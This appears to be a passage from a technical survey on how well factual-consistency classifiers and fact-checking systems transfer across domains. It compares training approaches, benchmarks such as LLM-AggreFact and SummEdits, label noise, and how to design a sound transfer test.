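Another way to prepare a classifier for unfamiliar text is to train it on many kinds of labelled text. AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues released in 2023, is a version of RoBERTa trained on 4.7 million document-claim pairs. The pairs come from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, fact checking, paraphrasing and summarisation (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). A program converts every example into this format. For a question-answering example, the passage becomes the document, and the question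 and answer become the claim.

AlignScore splits a long document into chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary being checked into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages these. A two-sentence summary with best scores of 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.65. This method works on documents of any length, but a sentence that combines facts from two distant chunks may score too low, and an error in one sentence of a long summary has little effect on the average.

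Including test datasets that a model was trained on can change which model ranks higher on TRUE, a collection of 11 test datasets. Three of the 11 (PAWS, FEVER and VitaminC) also supplied training examples for AlignScore, which averaged a ROC-AUC of 97.2% on those three and 82.0% on the other eight. Hosseini and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on GNLI, their artificial data from 38 domains, without using any of the 11. It averaged 84.1% on the same eight datasets, two points more than AlignScore, but AlignScore's average over all 11 is slightly higher. The T5 is also a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't show which training data are better.

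Wang and colleagues examined AlignScore's training data and found many poor examples. Some answers that a language model had generated as wrong ones were the same as the right answers. They filtered these out, dropped four datasets that didn't help, removed documents too long to fit in the model's input, and kept 20,000 pairs from each remaining dataset. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over three collections of test data, including TRUE.

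| Model and training data | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| AlignScore: RoBERTa, 4.7 million pairs | 83.2 |
| RoBERTa, 452,000 cleaned pairs | 84.1 |
| DeBERTa, existing NLI training only | 82.1 |
| The same DeBERTa, plus the 452,000 cleaned pairs | 86.0 |
| The same, plus edited names and numbers | 86.4 |

Wang and colleagues found that RoBERTa did slightly better than AlignScore with a tenth of the data. Adding more of the cleaned data lowered scores after 452,000 pairs for DeBERTa and 1.6 million for RoBERTa. Gekhman and colleagues had also found that adding examples with planted errors to ANLI made classifiers worse on XSum. Wang and colleagues chose the amount of data by its effect on the same benchmarks they report, so their gains are probably a little overstated.

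The last row of the table covers training on artificial errors. AlignScore gave a claim about Napoleon's wife Marie Louise a score of 0.97 even after Wang and colleagues changed her name to "Mari Louze". They added about 40,000 training pairs with edited names and numbers, which raised ROC-AUC on held-out name edits from 64.0% to 84.8%. The average over the three collections rose by only 0.4 points, so the added pairs helped mainly with the kinds of artificial errors they contained.

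Wang and colleagues also give separate scores for ten kinds of document in SummEdits, in which GPT-3.5 planted the errors. Their final version scored 81.3% on news, 86.0% on scientific papers and 72.1% on US bills. The score did not drop from news to science, but these planted errors may be easier to find than the errors in real scientific claims. On news, the original domain, the final version had a higher ROC-AUC than AlignScore on one set of CNN/DailyMail summaries (84.8% compared with 71.4%) but a lower one on another (84.5% compared with 89.6%).

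### How much pooling helps on new datasets

Agarwal (2024), in *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains*, trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Flan-T5 (780 million) on about 338,000 pairs from 11 datasets, most of them written or labelled by people. The datasets cover NLI, fact checking, yes-or-no questions and summaries. The table groups the 27 test sets and gives the average ROC-AUC for each group, calculated from the scores on the individual test sets.

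| Test sets | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Flan-T5, pooled data | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From datasets used in training (7) | 74.5 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 79.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries (5) | 77.7 | 66.3 | 70.8 | 66.4 |
| XSum summaries (3) | 71.3 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 77.0 |
| Dialogue summaries (4) | 77.3 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 79.3 |
| Claims with cited evidence (5) | 74.6 | 81.6 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
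| Others (3) | 73.6 | 79.2 | 76.1 | 72.7 |

Despite the paper's title, seven of the 27 test sets come from datasets that also supplied training examples. Llama 3 gained 9.6 points on those seven but only 0.6 on average on the other 20. Flan-T5 beats MiniCheck by two points over all 27 test sets, but by only 0.1 on the 20 from other datasets. The two models are about the same size, and MiniCheck was trained on 35,000 examples, roughly a tenth as many as Flan-T5.

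The small average change combines large gains and losses. Llama 3 improved by seven points on claims with cited evidence, such as search engine answers. It also improved on XSum, but two of the training datasets contain XSum summaries, so it had already trained on that style. The training data contained no CNN/DailyMail summaries, and Llama 3 lost 11 points on them.

Most of that loss comes from one test set, FIB, on which ROC-AUC fell from 89.9% to 47.4%. Without FIB, the loss on CNN/DailyMail is about four points. A simple measure of shared word sequences scores 4.7% on FIB's CNN/DailyMail summaries, so the wrong summaries nearly always share more wording with the article than the right ones do. A classifier that relies on copied wording will fail this test, so pooled training may have made Llama 3 rely on it more.

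The pool had no dialogues either, and Agarwal blames this for the weak results on dialogue summaries. Flan-T5 scored seven points below MiniCheck on those summaries. Pooling seems to help most with text that resembles something in the pool.

Small models may also lack the capacity to learn from wider data. When Hosseini and colleagues added GNLI to the ANLI training data, accuracy on ANLI's test examples fell from 48.3% to 37.9% for a T5 with 60 million parameters, but changed by less than half a point for the two larger versions. Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the small model gained 14 points on another dataset, WANLI, from the same kind of addition.

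Newer work has tried to widen the range of errors and reasoning in the training data instead of adding more datasets. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) added 25,200 artificial examples to 57,000 from ANLI. Checking the added claims requires combining several facts from Wikipedia. The largest gains came on two sets of complex claims, Hover and CoverBench. Hover's claims are also based on Wikipedia, so the gain there is stronger evidence of better reasoning than of transfer to a new domain.

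*InFi-Check* (2026) planted errors of several types in news and encyclopedic text, and raised a Qwen model's average on six benchmarks from 72.5% to 83.7%. The model also improved on FRANK, which the paper counts as out-of-distribution because its articles come from a different collection. But FRANK consists of news summaries, and news was already in the training data.

### Training on biomedical text

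A developer who knows where a classifier will be used can train it on text from that domain. Huang, Chan and Ji (2023) did this in *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* for a system that corrects wrong claims. The system turns parts of a claim into questions, answers them from the evidence and rewrites each answer as a possible correction. A classifier trained on DocNLI then scores how well the evidence supports each correction, and the system picks one that scores well and stays close to the original wording.

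Huang and colleagues' system did poorly on biomedical claims, so they trained its classifier and question-answering model for up to 5,000 more steps on two biomedical question sets, PubMedQA and BioASQ. SARI, which compares a correction with a reference answer, rose from 29.7 to 31.9 on SciFact's biomedical claims. SARI also rose on Wikipedia, the original domain, from 39.2 to 40.7, although three other measures fell slightly.

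These scores measure the quality of the corrections, not the classifier's accuracy. The best evidence about the classifier is a single example, a claim about the protein clathrin. Before the extra training, the classifier selected a statement that clathrin stabilises a cell structure during anaphase, one stage of cell division. Afterwards, it selected the correct statement, which named mitosis as a whole. SciFact's claims were new to the system, but the extra training had included biomedical text.

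In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained DeBERTa on HaluEval, whose errors ChatGPT had written on request. It reached a ROC-AUC of 97.7% on held-out HaluEval examples. They then tested it on SciFact, along with models trained on 484 SciFact examples. One of those models was PubMedBERT, which is pretrained on biomedical abstracts and papers.

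| Model and labelled training data | ROC-AUC on SciFact |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa, HaluEval only | 51.5 |
| DeBERTa, SciFact only | 58.2 |
| DeBERTa, HaluEval and then SciFact | 61.0 |
| PubMedBERT, SciFact only | 80.8 |

Only the first row tests an unseen domain. DeBERTa flagged nearly every scientific claim as wrong, and its F1 of 0.517 is what flagging every claim would give. A different threshold would not have helped much, since the ROC-AUC was close to 50%.

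Chundru and Biswas conclude that the pretraining text matters more than the labelled data. The test has only 106 examples, but its small size alone can't explain PubMedBERT's lead of about 20 points. But DeBERTa may have needed more labels. In a separate experiment, it learned almost nothing from 2,100 HaluEval examples, more than four times the number available from SciFact. PubMedBERT's pretraining data may also have included some of SciFact's abstracts. Chundru and Biswas didn't test PubMedBERT on HaluEval, so its performance on general text is unknown.

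### Writing training claims for the target documents

Leemann, Petridis and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-GDA*, adapted classifiers for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and a language model answers from them. Such a system may produce plenty of documents and answers, but nobody has labelled the answers. Auto-GDA uses them to create artificial training claims:

1. For each document, a language model writes some claims that the document supports and some that it doesn't, imitating the style of the system's real answers.
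2. An existing classifier, the teacher, estimates the probability r that the document supports each claim.
3. A program produces variants by rephrasing claims or deleting sentences. The teacher, or another classifier, estimates the probability t that each variant follows from the original claim.
4. The program keeps the claims that are closest to real answers, have the most certain labels and are hardest for the current classifier, which then trains on them.

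The probability that the document supports a variant is updated as follows:

new r = r × t + (1 − r) × (1 − t)

If r is 0.9 and t is 0.95, the new value is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A second edit with the same t lowers it to about 0.82, so the program becomes less sure of a label with each edit. The formula is approximate because its second term treats a variant as supported when the original was unsupported and the edit changed the meaning, but changing a false statement doesn't usually make it true.

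Leemann and colleagues compared this with further pretraining on unlabelled text from the target domain. That method trains DeBERTa to fill in masked words in the target text, then trains it on MNLI to relearn how to judge claims. The table gives ROC-AUC in percent. LFQA contains long answers to everyday questions.

| Classifier | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth answers | LFQA | SummEdits | Average |
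|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa before adaptation | 78.2 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 87.6 | 70.8 |
| Further pretraining on target text | 74.6 | 70.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 | 77.5 |
| Auto-GDA | 83.7 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 88.3 | 87.8 |
| Human labels from the target domain | 84.2 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| AlignScore, not adapted | 72.9 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o, not adapted | 89.2 | 86.5 | 89.6 | 88.0 | 88.3 |

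Further pretraining on unlabelled target text raised the average by almost seven points but lowered two of the four scores. The target text may not account for the whole gain, because another method, which trained on MNLI with small disturbances to the input and used no target text, averaged 76.9%. The clearest evidence that target text helped comes from RAGTruth's answers, where further pretraining scored 70.3% and the other method 56.6%. The two drops are also hard to interpret, because the original DeBERTa was trained on a large collection of datasets and the retrained one relearned the task from MNLI alone.

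Auto-GDA closed 96% of the gap between the unadapted DeBERTa and one trained on human labels. Most of the benefit came from the first step, since training on the language model's claims without variants or selection already gave 85.8%. The adapted classifier also nearly matched GPT-4o, a 2024 model that took about ten times as long to check a claim.

RAGTruth's errors are natural, so this result is good evidence that artificial errors can prepare a classifier for natural ones. Unlike FactCC's edits, Auto-GDA's claims came from a language model, resembled the answers to be checked, and referred to documents from the same collection. The experiment changed all three at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

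The method still needs some human labels. Leemann and colleagues used 35 to 143 labelled examples per dataset to choose the best of 50 settings. LFQA's test set has only 65 examples, so the scores on it are rough. The test documents were new but, by design, came from a familiar domain, and each domain needs its own classifier. Leemann and colleagues don't report how the adapted classifiers score on the original training data, and they leave open whether one small classifier can adapt to several domains without losing accuracy.

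## What evaluation across many domains shows

Unlike extra pretraining or wider training data, testing a classifier in more domains doesn't change it, so testing helps only if developers act on the results. They can choose a different classifier, move the threshold, or collect training data for a domain where the classifier failed. Once a domain has guided any of these choices, it no longer counts as unseen, and developers need a new one to measure transfer again.

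Developers might choose a different consistency checker depending on which test they use. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) tested specialised tools and language models on 150 examples from FactCC's artificial data, 125 of which contained errors. The specialised tool SummaC had a balanced accuracy of 96.8%, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4 with its best type of prompt. On SummEdits, a ten-domain benchmark that the team then built, SummaC scored 58.8% and GPT-4 scored 82.4%.

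### What the benchmarks contain

Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues released TRUE in 2022. SummEdits followed in 2023 and LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced, in 2024.

| | TRUE | SummEdits | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 11 datasets | 6,348 summaries in 10 domains | 29,320 test claims in 11 datasets |
| Texts | Summaries, dialogue, fact checking and paraphrases, many based on news or Wikipedia | News, podcasts, US bills, chats, Shakespeare, research abstracts, meetings, earnings calls, sales calls and sales emails | News and dialogue summaries, answers to questions, reasoning steps, Wikipedia sentences |
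| Origin of the claims | People and generators from before ChatGPT | Summaries that ChatGPT edited | Mostly language models |
| Errors | Natural and deliberate | Artificial | Natural |
| Labels | Human, from the original datasets | Human, made for the benchmark | Human, from the original datasets |

SummEdits is unusual because its errors are artificial but people checked every label. An annotator first read a document and its summary, and discarded the summary if it had any flaw. ChatGPT then wrote many slightly edited versions of each remaining summary, and the same annotator, already familiar with the document, only had to judge whether each edit introduced an error. After the team removed borderline cases, annotator agreement reached a kappa of 0.92. A new domain cost about $300, while Laban and colleagues estimate that labelling model-written summaries from scratch would cost $6,000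 per domain.

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for three of the ten domains and for the whole benchmark.

| Tool | News | Research abstracts | US bills | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 62.1 | 59.7 | 55.7 | 58.8 |
| QAFactEval | 74.6 | 67.5 | 54.4 | 65.7 |
| ChatGPT | 74.5 | 75.6 | 63.6 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 71.1 | 82.4 |
| Human annotators | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.5 | 90.9 |

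QAFactEval matched ChatGPT on news but dropped to near chance on bills. Laban and colleagues write that all three specialised tools they tested did best on news, though in their figures SummaC did slightly better on earnings calls (64.4%). GPT-4 did about as well on research abstracts as on news, but its score fell 12 points on bills, while people's fell less than three. These are 2023 models. The scores are for detecting ChatGPT's edits, so they are weak evidence of how well the models detect natural errors.

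LLM-AggreFact is the better benchmark for natural errors. Its overall score is the unweighted average of balanced accuracy on its 11 datasets, so the 358 claims in the smallest dataset count as much as the 16,371 in RAGTruth.

### Small and large models in 2026

In November 2026, the top five places on LLM-AggreFact's public leaderboard belonged to decision models, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) list these models' scores in *GauntletScore* and compare them with those of a checker they sell. They also tested a large general-purpose model, which they don't name, on a sample of 2,992 claims. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for that model and for two decision models from Bespoke Labs, with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

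| Text | Nimble, 9 billion | Nimble, 27 billion | Large general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 67.8 | 67.6 | 75.0 |
| XSum summaries | 78.5 | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| Interview summaries | 72.5 | 73.3 | 76.8 |
| Meeting summaries | 79.7 | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| Wikipedia sentences (WiCE) | 85.1 | 87.1 | 80.7 |
| Reasoning steps (REVEAL) | 88.6 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| Search-engine answers (ClaimVerify) | 71.4 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
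| ChatGPT answers (FactCheck-GPT) | 80.1 | 80.2 | 78.3 |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 60.1 | 60.4 | 60.3 |
| Answers to everyday questions (LFQA) | 82.7 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| RAGTruth | 88.9 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Average | 77.8 | 79.5 | 79.6 |

The averages are nearly the same. In the sample, the large model's score on a single dataset has a margin of error of about five points, and the margin is larger on CNN/DailyMail. Even the model's seven-point lead on CNN/DailyMail and its six-point deficit on WiCE could therefore partly be chance.

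The earlier pattern of good scores on news and poor scores elsewhere no longer holds. CNN/DailyMail, where FactCC did best, is now the second-hardest dataset for all three models. FactCG's version of DeBERTa, a far smaller classifier, scores 70.1% on it, more than any of the six published systems with the highest averages. However, only 57 of the 558 CNN/DailyMail test claims are unsupported, and one of the decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested detected only 21 of them.

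Do Rosario and Atef (2026) also compared costs in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*. They gave the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development data to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
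| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |

At these prices, checking the whole LLM-AggreFact test set would cost about $1.40 with Jev and $260 with Astra at low effort. The half-point difference in balanced accuracy has a margin of error of about five points, so Astra could be clearly better or worse. The difference in how many unsupported claims each accepts is much more certain. Astra rejects more claims, both supported and unsupported, which suits a user who mainly wants to stop unsupported claims and can recheck some good ones.

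Which model ranks higher also depends on the measure. Jev leads on plain accuracy (79.8% against 78.4%) because most of the claims are supported and Jev accepts more of them. Pooling all 495 claims before balancing gives Jev a balanced accuracy of 79.3%, six points higher than the average over datasets.

### Specialised text

Both kinds of model now do well on SciFact, where FactCC scored no better than chance. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 89.8 on SciFact, and OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt, had 93.2. Both did better there than on the claims from LLM-AggreFact. But the SciFact test had only about 90 claims, chosen after unclear ones were removed, and the models may have seen SciFact in training because it has been public since 2020.

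*Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that small language models fine-tuned on similar data outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-5 on biomedical claims at less than a fortieth of the cost, but some of that advantage came from shortcuts. The fine-tuned models reached a perfect F1 on claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, because an accidental cue in the data identified those claims. Models trained on SciFact performed drastically worse on HealthVer. In the other direction, a model trained on 1,008 HealthVer examples had an F1 of 74.3 for such claims in SciFact, compared with 60.8 for an older biomedical model trained on ten times as much data.

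ExpertQA, whose questions come from experts in many fields, is harder for all the systems. None of the leading published ones scores above 61%, and the unnamed large model does no better despite its size. In Do Rosario and Atef's sample, Astra scored 46% on ExpertQA and Jev 61%, but the sample had only eight unsupported ExpertQA claims. Vinod's results on BioNLI, where o1 reached 66%, also suggest that SciFact scores overstate how well models handle biomedical text. Large models have caught up on one familiar set of short abstracts, but the evidence doesn't show that they have done so on specialised text in general.

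### Fact-checking systems on four benchmarks

A fact-checking system usually has to find its own evidence before it judges a claim. In August 2026, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine such systems, counting random guessing as one, on four datasets:

- SciFact has claims written by experts and 5,183 research abstracts to search.
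- ClimateCheck has social-media posts about the climate and 394,269 abstracts.
- AVeriTeC has claims from fact-checking websites and a collection of web pages.
- ClimateFEVER has climate claims and Wikipedia passages.

SANCTUARY, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking contest, was the best system on SciFact, with a macro-F1 of 0.70. On ClimateCheck it fell to 0.31, below the 0.33 for random guessing. A simple statistical model that used only the words of the claim scored 0.59 there, but unlike SANCTUARY, it had been trained on ClimateCheck's claims.

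The size of SANCTUARY's fall is uncertain because the study reports an average F1 of 0.31 on ClimateCheck, but its scores for the three labels (0.71, 0.45 and 0.37) average 0.51. For SciFact, the label scores average 0.70, which matches the reported figure. One of the ClimateCheck figures must be wrong, but SANCTUARY's F1 falls a lot with either average.

The systems' rankings changed with the dataset and the measure. On AVeriTeC, the contest's dataset, the winner AIC CTU beat SANCTUARY by 0.54 to 0.22 on the official score. That score depends on the evidence a system finds. But SANCTUARY labeled more claims correctly, 71% against 61%. On ClimateCheck, AIC CTU had the higher accuracy and SANCTUARY the higher macro-F1.

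Much of the failure on ClimateCheck occurs during retrieval, before any system judges a claim. SANCTUARY's first five search results contained 65% of the relevant documents on SciFact and 12% on ClimateCheck. A consistency classifier doesn't search for its document, so it can't make retrieval errors. If a search returns an irrelevant abstract, "not supported" is the correct verdict for that abstract, but a fact-checking benchmark counts it as an error when the claim is true.

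To separate search errors from judgment errors, Usmanova and colleagues replaced the search results with evidence chosen by human annotators. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points, depending on the dataset. They measured this only on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and ran a smaller check with Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims. The table gives Claude's accuracy in percent.

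| Evidence | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 69.1 |
| Keyword search results | 38.1 | 60.0 |
| Chosen by annotators | 87.3 | 70.9 |

The team concludes that retrieval is the main bottleneck. This is convincing for AVeriTeC, where better evidence raised Claude's accuracy by 49 points. But on ClimateCheck, Claude still got 16 of 55 claims wrong when given the right evidence, only one fewer than with no evidence. The Llama results are similar. Adding the models' gains of 14 and 15 points to their ClimateCheck scores with search results gives about 42% and 50%, below the 53% and 54% they scored from the claim alone. The remaining errors come from misjudging the evidence or from doubtful labels.

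### How an average hides a failing domain

Suppose a hospital wants to check summaries of medical papers and can choose between two classifiers. The scores below are invented.

| Domain | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| News | 88% | 78% |
| Dialogue | 86% | 77% |
| Wikipedia | 85% | 78% |
| Web answers | 84% | 77% |
| Medical papers | 52% | 75% |
| Average | 79% | 77% |

A leaderboard would rank A first, although A scores close to chance on the only text the hospital cares about. Counting every claim equally can hide this weakness even more. If medical papers supply 2% of the claims and errors are equally common in every domain, A's pooled score is 0.98 × 85.75% + 0.02 × 52%, or about 85%.

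Something similar could happen on the real leaderboard. If the larger Nimble model guessed on ExpertQA and scored 50% instead of 60.4%, its average would fall only from 79.5% to 78.5%, which would still equal the fifth-best published average.

### Wrong labels

One objection to all these comparisons is that the benchmark labels are unreliable. Laban and colleagues checked the labels in the part of AggreFact with summaries by newer systems. An annotator read GPT-4's explanations for the 101 summaries that it had called inconsistent but the dataset had labelled consistent. In 80 cases GPT-4 had identified a real error, so at least 6% of the sample was mislabelled. The share may be higher, because this check couldn't find errors that GPT-4 had also missed.

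*Verifying the Verifiers* examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged each example, and three more automated judges reviewed the reasoning wherever a model disagreed with the label. People then read the 344 examples where that reasoning had passed every review. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all examples) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%). Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck from second to fifth among nine models and o1 from third to second.

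This procedure probably favours large language models. People looked for wrong labels only where one of the four models had flagged the label, so a mistake that all four shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. The team left those four out of the ranking, but two of them come from the same company as o1. They also warn against applying their percentages to the full datasets, because they had first filtered out unclear claims and balanced the labels.

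How much do wrong labels matter? Suppose a test has equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and a share e of each label is wrong at random. A classifier with true accuracy a agrees with a correct label with probability a, and with a wrong one with probability 1 − a, so:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If 7% of the labels are wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84.4%, one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 75.8%, and one that guesses at random still scores 50%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the first two shrinks from 10 points to 8.6.

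Random label errors can't easily explain the low scores on ExpertQA. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% to score 60%, 37.5% of the labels would have to be wrong. In the *Verifying the Verifiers* sample, 14 of 100 ExpertQA examples were ambiguous, and the number labelled unsupported fell from 50 to 29, one of the largest drops among the datasets. That is a lot of noise, but probably too little to explain the scores. However, *Verifying the Verifiers* had already filtered out 42% of the claims it collected across all the datasets, mostly because a model judged them too vague to check. The leaderboard still includes such claims, which may account for part of ExpertQA's difficulty.

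Systematic errors are more troublesome because they can change how classifiers rank, as MiniCheck's fall suggests. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models review 40 of their systems' mistakes. Both attributed 38% of them to a wrong or debatable label, and the team treats differences below about five points as noise. By that standard, the five best published systems on LLM-AggreFact are tied, since their averages are within one point of each other.

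### Designing a sound transfer test

A test of transfer should hold out whole domains. Hobbs and Hinson were unusually careful to freeze their checker and commit to a plan before running it once on the test claims. But they had chosen its rules using development claims from the same 11 datasets as the test claims. Their score of 79.5% shows that the rules work on new claims from those datasets, but not how well the checker would do on a new dataset.

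Holding out later dates is just as important, and the test should vary date and domain separately. *HALLMARK* did this in a test of how well 11 language models check references to scientific papers. The models flagged more genuine references in biomedicine than in machine learning, but comparing references of similar age showed that most of this difference arose because the biomedical papers were newer. The equivalent test for consistency classifiers uses old and new documents from both a familiar and an unfamiliar domain, and the same generators should write the claims for all four groups.

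Developers should also fix the threshold before they see any test labels. Do Rosario and Atef built a system that sends a claim to Astra only when Jev is unsure. It scored 75.8% when they chose the cut-off on the test claims and 74.1% when they chose it on other claims. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* recommends that users explore tuning the threshold for each dataset in practice. That is sensible for users with labels from the target domain, but it doesn't measure how well a classifier handles a domain without labels. The best threshold differs even between CNN/DailyMail and XSum, so a report should give both balanced accuracy at the fixed threshold and ROC-AUC, to show how much of a failure users could fix by re-tuning the threshold on new labels.

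Each domain needs its own score, with a margin of error and separate rates for correct claims accepted and errors detected. The evaluation should also test a model given only the claim, because a high score without the document shows that the data contains a shortcut like the one in the biomedical data.

The test should use natural errors, which makes it expensive. If balanced accuracy is around 75%, measuring it to within five points takes about 145 correct and 145 incorrect claims per domain. When 14% of claims are wrong, annotators have to read over 1,000 to find 145 errors. Laban and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 minutes per summary for careful labelling, which comes to more than $10,000 per domain at their rate of $20 an hour. A language model could save money by preselecting suspicious claims, but the test would then miss the errors that such models overlook. Annotators should therefore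 also label a random sample of the remaining claims.
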